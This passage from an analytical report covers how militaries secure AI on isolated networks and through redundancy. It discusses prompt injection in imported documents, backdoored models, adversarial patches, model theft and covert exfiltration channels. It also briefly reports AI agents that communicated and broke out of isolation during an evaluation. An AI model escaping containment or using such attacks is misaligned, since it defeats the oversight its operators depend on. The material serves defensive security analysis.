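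Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some users more trusting without making them better at judging the advice. The participants were members of the public looking at images, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about a planning staff reading summaries.

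Review can still be valuable if people can compare the summary with its sources. References beside each sentence help a reader catch invented claims, but not omissions. To catch omissions, the planner needs a list of the reports the model read and a list of the units that appear in them but not in the summary.

Staff also need time to check summaries against their sources. If each check took ten minutes, checking a thousand summaries a day, about as many as the targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could spare the staff, but only if its commanders did not treat the check as a delay.

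Checking a random sample of summaries takes less work. If a second analyst reads all the sources for 5 percent of summaries and spots every manipulation in them, the chance of finding at least one of m manipulated summaries is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. For 20 manipulated summaries, this is about 64 percent. Sampling could reveal a sustained campaign, but a single altered summary would have a 95 percent chance of reaching the planner unchecked.

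## Running AI on isolated networks

Many attacks on AI need a network connection from outside. An intruder may use it to alter a database, send a model thousands of queries or receive documents that the AI gathered by following a hidden instruction. Armed forces therefore keep much of their most sensitive AI on networks with no route to the internet. How much this helps depends on the attack and on whether the network is truly isolated.

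### What counts as an air gap

The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines two systems as air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them "only manually, under human control". Someone who carries a disk from one computer to another meets both conditions, but a device that automatically forwards files between two networks meets neither, however carefully it inspects the files.

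People often use the term for three other arrangements. One is a classified network with many users, such as SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main network for secret information, which connects bases around the world. Encryption keeps its traffic apart from the internet, and automated devices pass some data between it and less secret networks. Any user could also misuse their access. In 2010 the army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them copied from SIPRNet onto discs.

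A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial provider runs for government customers, separately from its public cloud. According to Google's documentation, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no connection to Google or the internet, even for routine management. But several agencies may share a classified region, and their staff reach it over classified networks, so an attacker who already has an account on one of those networks does not need to cross an air gap to reach it.

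Losing its radio link does not isolate a drone from attack. Its crew connects it to other equipment before and after the flight. During the flight, its camera records whatever the enemy puts in front of it, and the enemy may shoot it down and keep the computer.

Esti Peshin, a former head of the cyber division at Israel Aerospace Industries, argues in The Jerusalem Post that modern defence systems no longer work as closed, air-gapped platforms because they depend on software updates, remote connections and shared data. This is one executive's opinion, and some closed systems remain, but the pressure towards connection is real. Collins (2026) reports in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* that the US Air Force is prioritising automated multi-level security, which lets people with different clearances use the same system while each sees only what they are cleared to see.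 Under CISA's definition, automating a transfer ends the air gap. The looser term "isolated network" covers any network without a direct route to the internet, whether or not it is air-gapped.

### Getting a model inside

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed public account of how a commercial model reaches a classified network. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out as undisputed facts how models are handed over, tested and replaced. The steps in between follow ordinary practice on closed networks.

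1. The vendor trains a model and hands it over. Anthropic's role in deployment ended with supplying the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test it. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. The vendor does not supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback.
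3. Staff bring the weights inside on a disk or through a one-way link, then check the file's hash and signature. They do the same for the software that runs the model, including drivers and code libraries, which may have flaws of their own.
4. Engineers load the weights onto local hardware. They must also remove or replace every function that normally contacts the vendor, such as licence checks and automatic updates.
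5. Approved links supply the model with documents, images and sensor data from other networks.
6. When a better version appears, engineers replace the whole model. Nobody can patch Claude like conventional software, so each new version goes through the process from the start.

The size of the file affects several of these steps. A language model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 400 gigabytes. Just holding the weights would take five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small object detector for a drone may occupy only 6 megabytes and run on a single chip.

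The signature check in step 3 confirms that the file is the one the vendor released. Only the tests in step 2 might reveal a backdoor that was in the model from the start, but ordinary test prompts are unlikely to contain its trigger.

Some older file formats for storing models can include program code that runs when an engineer opens the file. Newer formats contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Requiring a newer format is one of the cheaper precautions, and it prevents someone from hiding conventional malware in the model file.

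### One-way links and cross-domain solutions

Carrying disks by hand is too slow for a headquarters that receives new imagery every few minutes. Many isolated networks therefore accept data through a one-way link, often called a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fibre joins a transmitter on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever software an intruder installs on the isolated network.

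This has an awkward side effect, because the receiver cannot report that something went missing. On an ordinary network, a computer asks for lost packets (the small pieces into which networks divide a file) again. A diode's sender has to add enough repetition in advance. If each packet has an independent chance q of being lost, and the sender transmits every packet r times, a file of N packets arrives complete with probability

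P = (1 − qʳ)ᴺ.

If a 100-gigabyte model travels as 100 million packets and one packet in 10,000 goes missing, a single transmission will almost certainly arrive damaged. Sending the file twice raises the chance of receiving a complete copy to about 37 percent, and sending it three times raises it to 99.99 percent. Real products use error-correcting codes, which need less repetition. A hash check on arrival must still confirm that the copy is intact, and if it isn't, someone has to request another by a separate route.

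A cross-domain solution is a controlled device or service that inspects data moving between networks of different classification. It may work in one direction or both, and often includes a diode. In *Pattern: Safely Importing Data*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends three operations for importing data. The importing system converts a complicated file into a simple format, such as a photograph into a plain grid of colour values. It also ends the original network connection and starts a new one, and verifies that the simplified data has the expected structure and plausible content. The conversion discards the original file's structure, along with any malicious code in it.

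These operations protect the computer that opens the file much better than the model that interprets it. A grid of colour values still contains the adversarial patch on the truck, since the patch is part of the picture. Converting a document to plain text can even make a hidden instruction harder to detect. Software could detect the one in the intercepted fuel list because its print was too faint to read, but conversion would keep the instruction and remove the faint formatting. Converting the page to an image and reading back only the visible words would remove the instruction, although one in normal print would survive both methods.

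The rules for classified networks add to this weakness. Their designers have traditionally worried most about leaks, so material can move up from a less secret network after fairly light checks, while moving it down requires much stricter ones. Some industrial plants check incoming data more strictly than outgoing data, because a false command to a machine could be more dangerous than a leaked reading. A targeting system needs strict checks in both directions, since it contains secrets and acts on what it receives.

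### Eight firms on the Pentagon's classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms to deploy AI on its classified networks, and hours later it added Oracle as the eighth. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

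Eight firms had been cleared, but some were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no date for when their models would be available. The Miami Herald also pointed out that the cloud companies host other firms' models, so the agreements with the model makers matter more.

Anthropic was missing from the list, although its model Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Maven. The company had refused to drop contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

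The main change since May is that the Pentagon has moved most of its classified AI work off Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, including all of the Maven work months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The original deadline had passed about a week before he spoke. Michael also compared Maven users' experiences with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which suggests that at least two replacements were running there.

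### Whether the vendor keeps control

The dispute was partly about what an isolated network prevents. In a March memorandum justifying the exclusion, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April.

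The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the prompts that the Pentagon gave it. The model also could not change by itself. The ban on certain uses was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In August the court set aside the exclusion that it had the power to review.

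The government's better argument was that Anthropic might manipulate future updates. Its lawyer made this argument at a hearing, without disputing that the company lacks control after deployment, S&P Global reports. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in September when it ruled on a separate exclusion under a broader law, a decision covered in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

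The vote was two to one. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings interpret different laws, but their technical accounts are compatible. Isolation removes a vendor's live control over a model, but the vendor can still influence the next one unless the armed forces stop updating or train their own. The same is true of a hostile employee at the vendor or an intruder in its training systems. The judges disagreed about motives, but somebody has to test each new version whatever the motive.

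### What isolation stops and what it lets through

An air gap works best against attacks that need a continuing exchange with the outside, such as extracting a model by querying it or downloading its weights. It also stops malware from contacting its owner for instructions. On an isolated network, the backdoored agents of Hu and colleagues could not have downloaded the attacker's script, but a backdoor that only changed an answer would still work.

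Isolation limits prompt injection in the same way. A hidden sentence can't make an assistant email documents to an outside address if the network has no outside connection. But it can still make the assistant omit an engineer company from a summary, because that attack happens entirely inside the network.

| Attack class | What isolation does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, including adversarial patches | Nothing | The scene itself, in genuine sensor data |
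| Degraded inference feed | Keeps remote intruders away from the feed | Jamming or dazzling of the sensor |
| Poisoning of training data | Nothing, if the poisoning precedes import | Imported datasets and models |
| Poisoning of a consulted database | Stops edits from outside | False documents among collected intelligence; edits by insiders |
| Backdoor | Blocks contact with an outside server | The planted behaviour, and triggers in ordinary data |
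| Model extraction | Stops queries from outside | Queries by insiders, or to a captured device |
| Theft of weights | Stops live copying over the internet | Disks, insiders and captured devices |
| Prompt injection | Limits what the attacker can receive | Instructions in imported documents |
| Conventional malware | Removes the direct route in | Removable media, updates and new hardware |

The protections in the middle column depend on the network actually being isolated. Physical separation is easier to verify than separation by software, where one wrong setting or flaw can open an unintended route. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another and broken out during an OpenAI evaluation in July.

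Isolation also does little to stop insiders. Users can query the model, copy documents and edit records, depending on their permissions. Attackers who can't connect from outside have more reason to recruit one of these users.

### Attacks carried by hand

The best-known breach of an American classified network began in 2008, when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious program, later known as Agent.BTZ, spread unnoticed through US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks. *Defending a New Domain* (2010), by William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, describes the incident and attributes it to a foreign intelligence agency.

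Agent.BTZ was built for spying and needed a way to send data back to its operators. Lynn wrote that the program was poised to deliver operational plans to an adversary, but he did not report that it had delivered any. The infection led the Pentagon to ban removable drives in November 2008. The Pentagon relaxed the ban in 2010 because units still had to move files between networks.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, shows that malware can do damage without a connection to its operators. It attacked the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) of the security company Symantec traced its spread to computers at five organisations with a presence in Iran. From there it could travel on removable drives and across local networks. Its designers built everything needed for the sabotage into the program because they expected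 the target computers to have no internet access.

Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and did nothing harmful elsewhere. Once it found them, it changed the speed of the machines and hid the changes from the engineers. A backdoored model could similarly remain harmless until specific conditions were met, although few attackers would know the model as well as Stuxnet's designers evidently knew the equipment at Natanz.

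A more recent group, GoldenJackal, got data out of isolated computers as well as malware in. Porolli (2024), of the security company ESET, describes its campaigns in *Mind the (Air) Gap*. The group targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and a European Union government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. Its malware infected a computer with internet access, waited for someone to plug in a USB drive, and put malicious software on the drive. When someone plugged the drive into an isolated computer, that software collected information and saved it to the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected computer, the malware there sent the information to the attackers.

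In that case staff moved the data by hand, so the computers may have met both of CISA's conditions for an air gap. The attackers used these routine transfers to move data slowly into and out of the isolated network. A one-way link for imports would have made it much harder to get data out, provided that staff no longer carried drives back from the isolated side.

GoldenJackal's method is typical. *Jumping the Air Gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2021), also from ESET, compared 17 sets of malware built to attack isolated networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. The sample contains only discovered malware, so it probably under-represents insiders and more unusual methods. Still, it is good evidence that controlling removable media should come before more exotic precautions.

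None of these cases involved an attack on an AI model, but AI gives staff more reasons to bring data across the gap. A machine controller can run the same program for years, while an intelligence assistant needs new documents every day. If one import in 10,000 carried something harmful past the checks, independently of the others, a network with 12 imports a year would have about a 0.1 percent chance of letting in at least one harmful import that year, while a network with 50 imports a day would have an 84 percent chance. The error rate is invented, but the comparison shows why a check that suits an occasional software update may be too weak for an intelligence feed.

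### Covert channels

Isolated computers also give off radio waves, sound, heat and light. Malware can use these emissions as a covert channel by varying them to send data to a nearby receiver. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many such channels in the laboratory. The table gives published results for four experiments, one for each type of emission.

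| Class | Range | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 to 7 metres | 13 to 60 bytes per second |
| Sound | Up to 8 metres | Up to 900 bits per hour |
| Heat | Up to 40 centimetres | 1 to 8 bits per hour |
| Light | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 bits per second |

All of these covert channels require malware already on the isolated computer, so they can't begin an attack. In these demonstrations, they carried information out after an earlier infection through a drive, a supplier or an insider. The attacker also needs a receiver within range. Keeping phones out of the room and shielding the equipment make that difficult.

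The low data rates of covert channels limit what a thief can take. A 256-bit encryption key would take 17 minutes to send by sound at the highest rate in the table, and at least 32 hours by heat. The 400-gigabyte language model would take about 25 years by light and more than 200 by radio, so covert channels are a poor way to steal large models. A 6-megabyte drone detector would take only a little over three hours by light or about 28 by radio, though an enemy who wants that model may find it easier to recover a crashed drone.

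Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz found no known or suspected use of such channels in any of the 17 sets of malware they studied. A capable intelligence service might still use them, but for most isolated AI systems an overlooked USB port is probably a more urgent problem.

### How late patches arrive

Isolation delays repairs as well as attacks. On a connected computer, software updates can install themselves within hours of release. On an isolated network, somebody has to notice the update, download it elsewhere, check it, bring it across and test it. If staff import updates every T days and need k days for checking, a patch released at a random moment waits on average

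k + T/2

days, and at worst k + T. With monthly imports and five days of checks, that means 20 days on average and up to 35.

Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of the release of a fix. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models, and word leaked before the fixes were ready. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, although SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed*.

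That left about five days between the fix and the first confirmed break-ins. An isolated network on the monthly schedule would probably still have been waiting for its patch. The delay would have been less dangerous there than on the internet, because outsiders couldn't send anything to its servers. But an attacker may get in another way, such as through an infected drive that compromises one workstation, and unpatched flaws in the network's internal websites could then help the attacker reach the rest. Staff who trust the air gap too much may leave such flaws open for months.

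Emergency imports can deliver a patch sooner, but they leave less time for checks, and an attacker could disguise malware as an urgent fix. A sensible compromise is to prepare the procedure in advance, so that a small team can verify the patch's signature, test it on a copy of the network and install it within a day or two. Shutting down the affected service in the meantime is somewhat inconvenient but requires no import.

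### Old models, unseen failures and scarce computing power

New models reach isolated networks late for similar reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. About 14 months later, in May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed it in a cloud without internet access for American intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's 30-day rule now requires much faster adoption.

Recent experience suggests this will be hard even on less strictly isolated networks. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it launched on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). When Claude's removal began, Scientific American noted that swapping one model for another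 looks quick on paper. The military had six months to make that change and still missed the deadline.

An old model can be as good a choice as a newer one. Because it doesn't change, its test results remain valid and its users learn where it fails. But it also keeps its known weaknesses. Resistance to prompt injection improved a great deal during 2026, and a network that kept a model from late 2025 would have missed most of the improvement. The enemy may also have had a year to practise attacks on the public version.

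Isolation also ends most help from the vendor. On a public service, a vendor can watch for suspicious activity across many customers and, after seeing an attack once, block it for all of them. Claude's commercial version had safeguards that could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The version for national security customers could only record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic couldn't read. This kept military secrets from the company, but it left the Pentagon and its contractors to notice attacks by themselves. They may also be unable to send the vendor a prompt that caused a failure for diagnosis, because the prompt is classified.

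Computing power is the most visible expense. A company can rent more processors from a public cloud when its workload surges, but an isolated network has only those already installed. Separate networks can't share capacity either. Suppose three networks each need 10 processors most of the time and 30 at their busiest, and their busy periods never coincide. A shared pool would need 50 processors (30 + 10 + 10), while three isolated networks would need 90, of which 60 would be idle most of the time. Local hardware also needs its own power, cooling and cleared technicians, and an army that concentrates it in one data centre could lose it all at once.

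When AI resources are scarce, people may be tempted to bypass the official system. One American official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which has no air gap, and didn't describe taking sensitive work home. But staff on an isolated network with an older model and a long queue would be at least as tempted. If they retype a classified question into a public assistant, the information bypasses the network's diodes and filters.

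## Redundancy and fallback

Isolation does not protect against a truck painted to fool the AI, a jammed satellite signal or a missile that hits a server room. Engineers usually prepare for such problems with redundancy, which means having several components that can do the same job, and a fallback, which is a simpler way of working if the main one fails. Aircraft and nuclear power stations have long relied on both, but mostly to protect against accidents. Enemies are harder to guard against because they can look for an attack that defeats the system and its backup together.

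### When three detectors miss the same target

Suppose three detectors watch the same road, and each misses 10 percent of targets. A target escapes only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Misses are seldom independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several supposedly separate components at once. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical causes. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on estimating this risk, beginning with a 1975 reactor safety study.

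The beta-factor method gives a simple estimate. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that affect all the components, and that the remaining failures are independent. If n components each fail with probability p, the chance that they all fail together is roughly

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

For the three detectors, with 30 percent of misses due to a shared cause, this gives

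0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.030, or 3 percent.

That miss rate is 30 times the rate for independent detectors. Nearly all of it comes from βp, which doesn't depend on the number of detectors, so even ten detectors would all miss the same 3 percent of targets. Lowering β to 0.1 would cut the rate for three detectors to about 1.1 percent. Making the detectors more different therefore reduces missed targets more than adding detectors does.

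Under attack, β depends on the enemy's actions as well as the equipment. Suppose all three detectors were trained on photographs of plain trucks and would all miss a striped one. This shared weakness hardly affects β in peacetime tests, because striped trucks are rare. But if the enemy stripes half its trucks, at least half of them will escape all three detectors. The enemy has a strong incentive to look for a shared weakness, because finding one trick that defeats all three detectors takes less effort than finding a separate trick for each.

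Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply this kind of analysis to software. They point out that a simultaneous failure needs both a cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. For image detectors, the coupling could be a shared camera, shared training pictures or a shared base model. A designer can often remove one of these without knowing which attack the enemy will choose.

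### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Some programmers hoped to avoid common-cause failures by having different people separately write versions of the same program. The versions would run together, and a voter would accept the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

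Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers were students at two American universities. Each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

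Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without copying from one another. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher can't fully explain the shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

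Voting can still help. The published counts can be used to estimate how a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have performed, assuming the result is wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong.

| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Vote among three, with the failures that occurred | 37 |
| Vote among three, if failures had been independent | 1 |

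Voting would have made the system about 19 times more reliable, a worthwhile gain. Expecting an improvement of several hundred times, and skipping other testing because of it, would have been a mistake.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment used small programs for one problem, so its numbers may not carry over to other software. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need.

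N-version programming has become attractive again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. If the same model writes every version, its recurring mistakes may be another reason for the versions to fail together.

### What neural networks share

Two neural networks can have much more in common than two students' programs. They may share training pictures, an architecture or a base model, which is a large, general model that developers fine-tune for their own purposes. Any of these can help an attack transfer from one network to the other.

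Developers now commonly build many different applications on the same public vision models, as Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) note in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Their attack disrupts the base model's internal description of an image, on which all the later tasks depend, so it doesn't need to target a particular task. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) extends the approach to video models, for an attacker who has the public base model but not the data used to fine-tune the victim's version. An army might buy a drone detector from one company and a checking program from another, and find that the same altered picture can defeat both if they share a base model.

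Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models, which matters to a staff that wants one model to check another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

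independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent.

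Many of Kohli's questions were ambiguous, and an "error" was a disagreement with the majority of 100 human readers. Mathematics is a cleaner test. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, but even the lower end of Chen's 95 percent interval, 3.0 percent, is above the prediction. A buyer who compares models only two at a time may therefore underestimate how often the whole group fails.

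Voting can even reduce accuracy if weaker models outnumber a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

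Buying from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Replacing one with a less similar model might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2 percent. But if the replacement accepts 25 percent of false claims, the joint rate rises to 9.5 percent.

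Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice. They used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the joint rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the joint rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It is therefore better to choose a checker for its accuracy than for its difference from the model it checks.

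Models from different companies may be much the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

These experiments measured ordinary mistakes by language models, with no attacker, so they don't give a value of β for a drone's target detector. But they do make it unwise to start by assuming that errors are independent across the eight vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks. An army could measure shared errors on its own questions with fairly little effort.

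### RAND's spare models and multiple scales

Zhang and colleagues tested a form of redundancy in which an army splits its training data into several parts and trains a model on each. The army uses one model at a time, rather than having them vote, and keeps the others in reserve. If the enemy steals the model in use, the army replaces it with a spare, and the enemy no longer has the advantage of knowing the exact weights.

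This method worked badly on RAND's small image classifier. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for the full model. The full model still kept 8 percent after its weights were stolen, so switching to a spare would recover 2 to 4 percentage points at most, and the army would have used a weaker model from the start. RAND recommends the method only where theft is very likely.

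Spares each trained on all the data would probably be more accurate, but they would also be more similar to the stolen model. RAND did not test spares trained this way.

Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful about detection at several scales. A patch works only if the detector can resolve its pattern, so they suggest enlarging and shrinking each image and giving the copies to models trained for different target sizes. A patch that fools one model should fail against another, and the disagreement can alert a person. If several models are too expensive, RAND suggests using one that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which forces the enemy to make very large patches.

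The field test with the Jeep supports part of this argument, since patches that worked close up failed from higher altitudes. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the combined detector. An attacker can compute a patch for many sizes at once, although that usually weakens it. Stripes over a whole truck are a bigger worry, because they stay visible at every scale where the truck is recognisable. All the copies also come from one camera, so bright light or mud on the lens would spoil them all.

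### Fusing camera, radar and signals

Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensor, such as camera and radar, into one judgement. RAND's scenario used a camera, an imaging radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable target. A printed patch has no effect on a radar image, and neither paint nor a reflector disguises a radio transmission. Because the sensors don't share a picture, an attacker loses the most obvious way to defeat them all at once. RAND argued for fusion on these grounds but did not build a fused system to attack.

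How the software combines the sensors' reports matters as much as the choice of sensors. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10 percent of real targets and gives a false alarm at 5 percent of empty places, and their errors are independent.

| Sensors that must report a target | Real targets missed | False alarms | Sensors an enemy must defeat to hide a target | Sensors an enemy must fool to create one |
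|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 3 |

No rule for combining sensors is best against both hiding and decoys. A search that sends every report to an analyst can accept a detection by a single sensor. A weapon needs all its sensors to agree, even though the enemy can then protect a vehicle by defeating just one of them.

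Zhang and colleagues at RAND use a civilian accident to warn that several sensors can fail together and defeat a majority vote. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. However, Zhang and colleagues also read the investigation as showing that the car relied on one sensor at a time and did not really fuse their data. The crash therefore better supports their other recommendation, to keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

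Since then, most tests of fused systems have involved cars. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, altered recorded data for five programs that combine camera and radar. The next table shows results for two object detectors, scored by mean average precision, and a distance-estimation program, scored by average error. The detectors' starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each test is meaningful.

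| Program | Camera images badly blurred | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|
| CRN (detector) | 0.473 → 0.354 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| RADIANT (detector) | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.370 |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error; higher is worse) | 2.04 → 10.42 | 2.04 → 2.09 |

The programs relied mainly on the camera, so losing most of the radar data had little effect, and the radar could not compensate when the camera failed. A buyer who tested only attacks on the radar would have thought these systems very robust.

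The detectors may have done worse than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera's images, and the scores levelled off at nearly the same values under several kinds of blur. If the scores also count objects seen by the other cameras, the detectors may have missed almost everything in front of the car.

Zhou and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time. Adversarial attacks can now target several kinds of sensor at once, whereas in 2022 RAND wrote that they were limited to one kind. In *SoK* (2026), Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles, including one in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. They also simulated a combined infrared-laser and lidar attack that created a convincing obstacle where there was none. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes computed objects that work against both camera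 detectors and camera-lidar detectors. The method needs only the detectors' confidence scores, not their weights.

Fusion still makes the attacker's job harder, as *Agent-OBJ* acknowledges. Most of this work was done in simulation or on recorded data, and a car's sensors work at much shorter range than a surveillance aircraft's. The evidence for the defences is also thin. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose defences based on fusion, but Khan and colleagues found that these studies often do not test them against an attacker who targets the fusion itself.

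An army can sometimes fool several sensors without a computer-designed object. A dummy tank with a realistic shape, a metal frame and a small radio could lead camera, radar and signals analysts to the same false conclusion. Sensor fusion would then make the decoy more credible, because three apparently separate sources agree.

### Backups that work differently

A backup is most likely to survive an attack if it works differently from the main system. For a drone that steers with a neural network, the backup could be a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify mathematically. The network flies the drone most of the time, but if it heads towards an accident, a monitor switches to the simple controller while there is still time to avoid one.

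Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at speed v, can slow down at rate a and needs time t to switch controllers. It can stop within

d = vt + v²/(2a).

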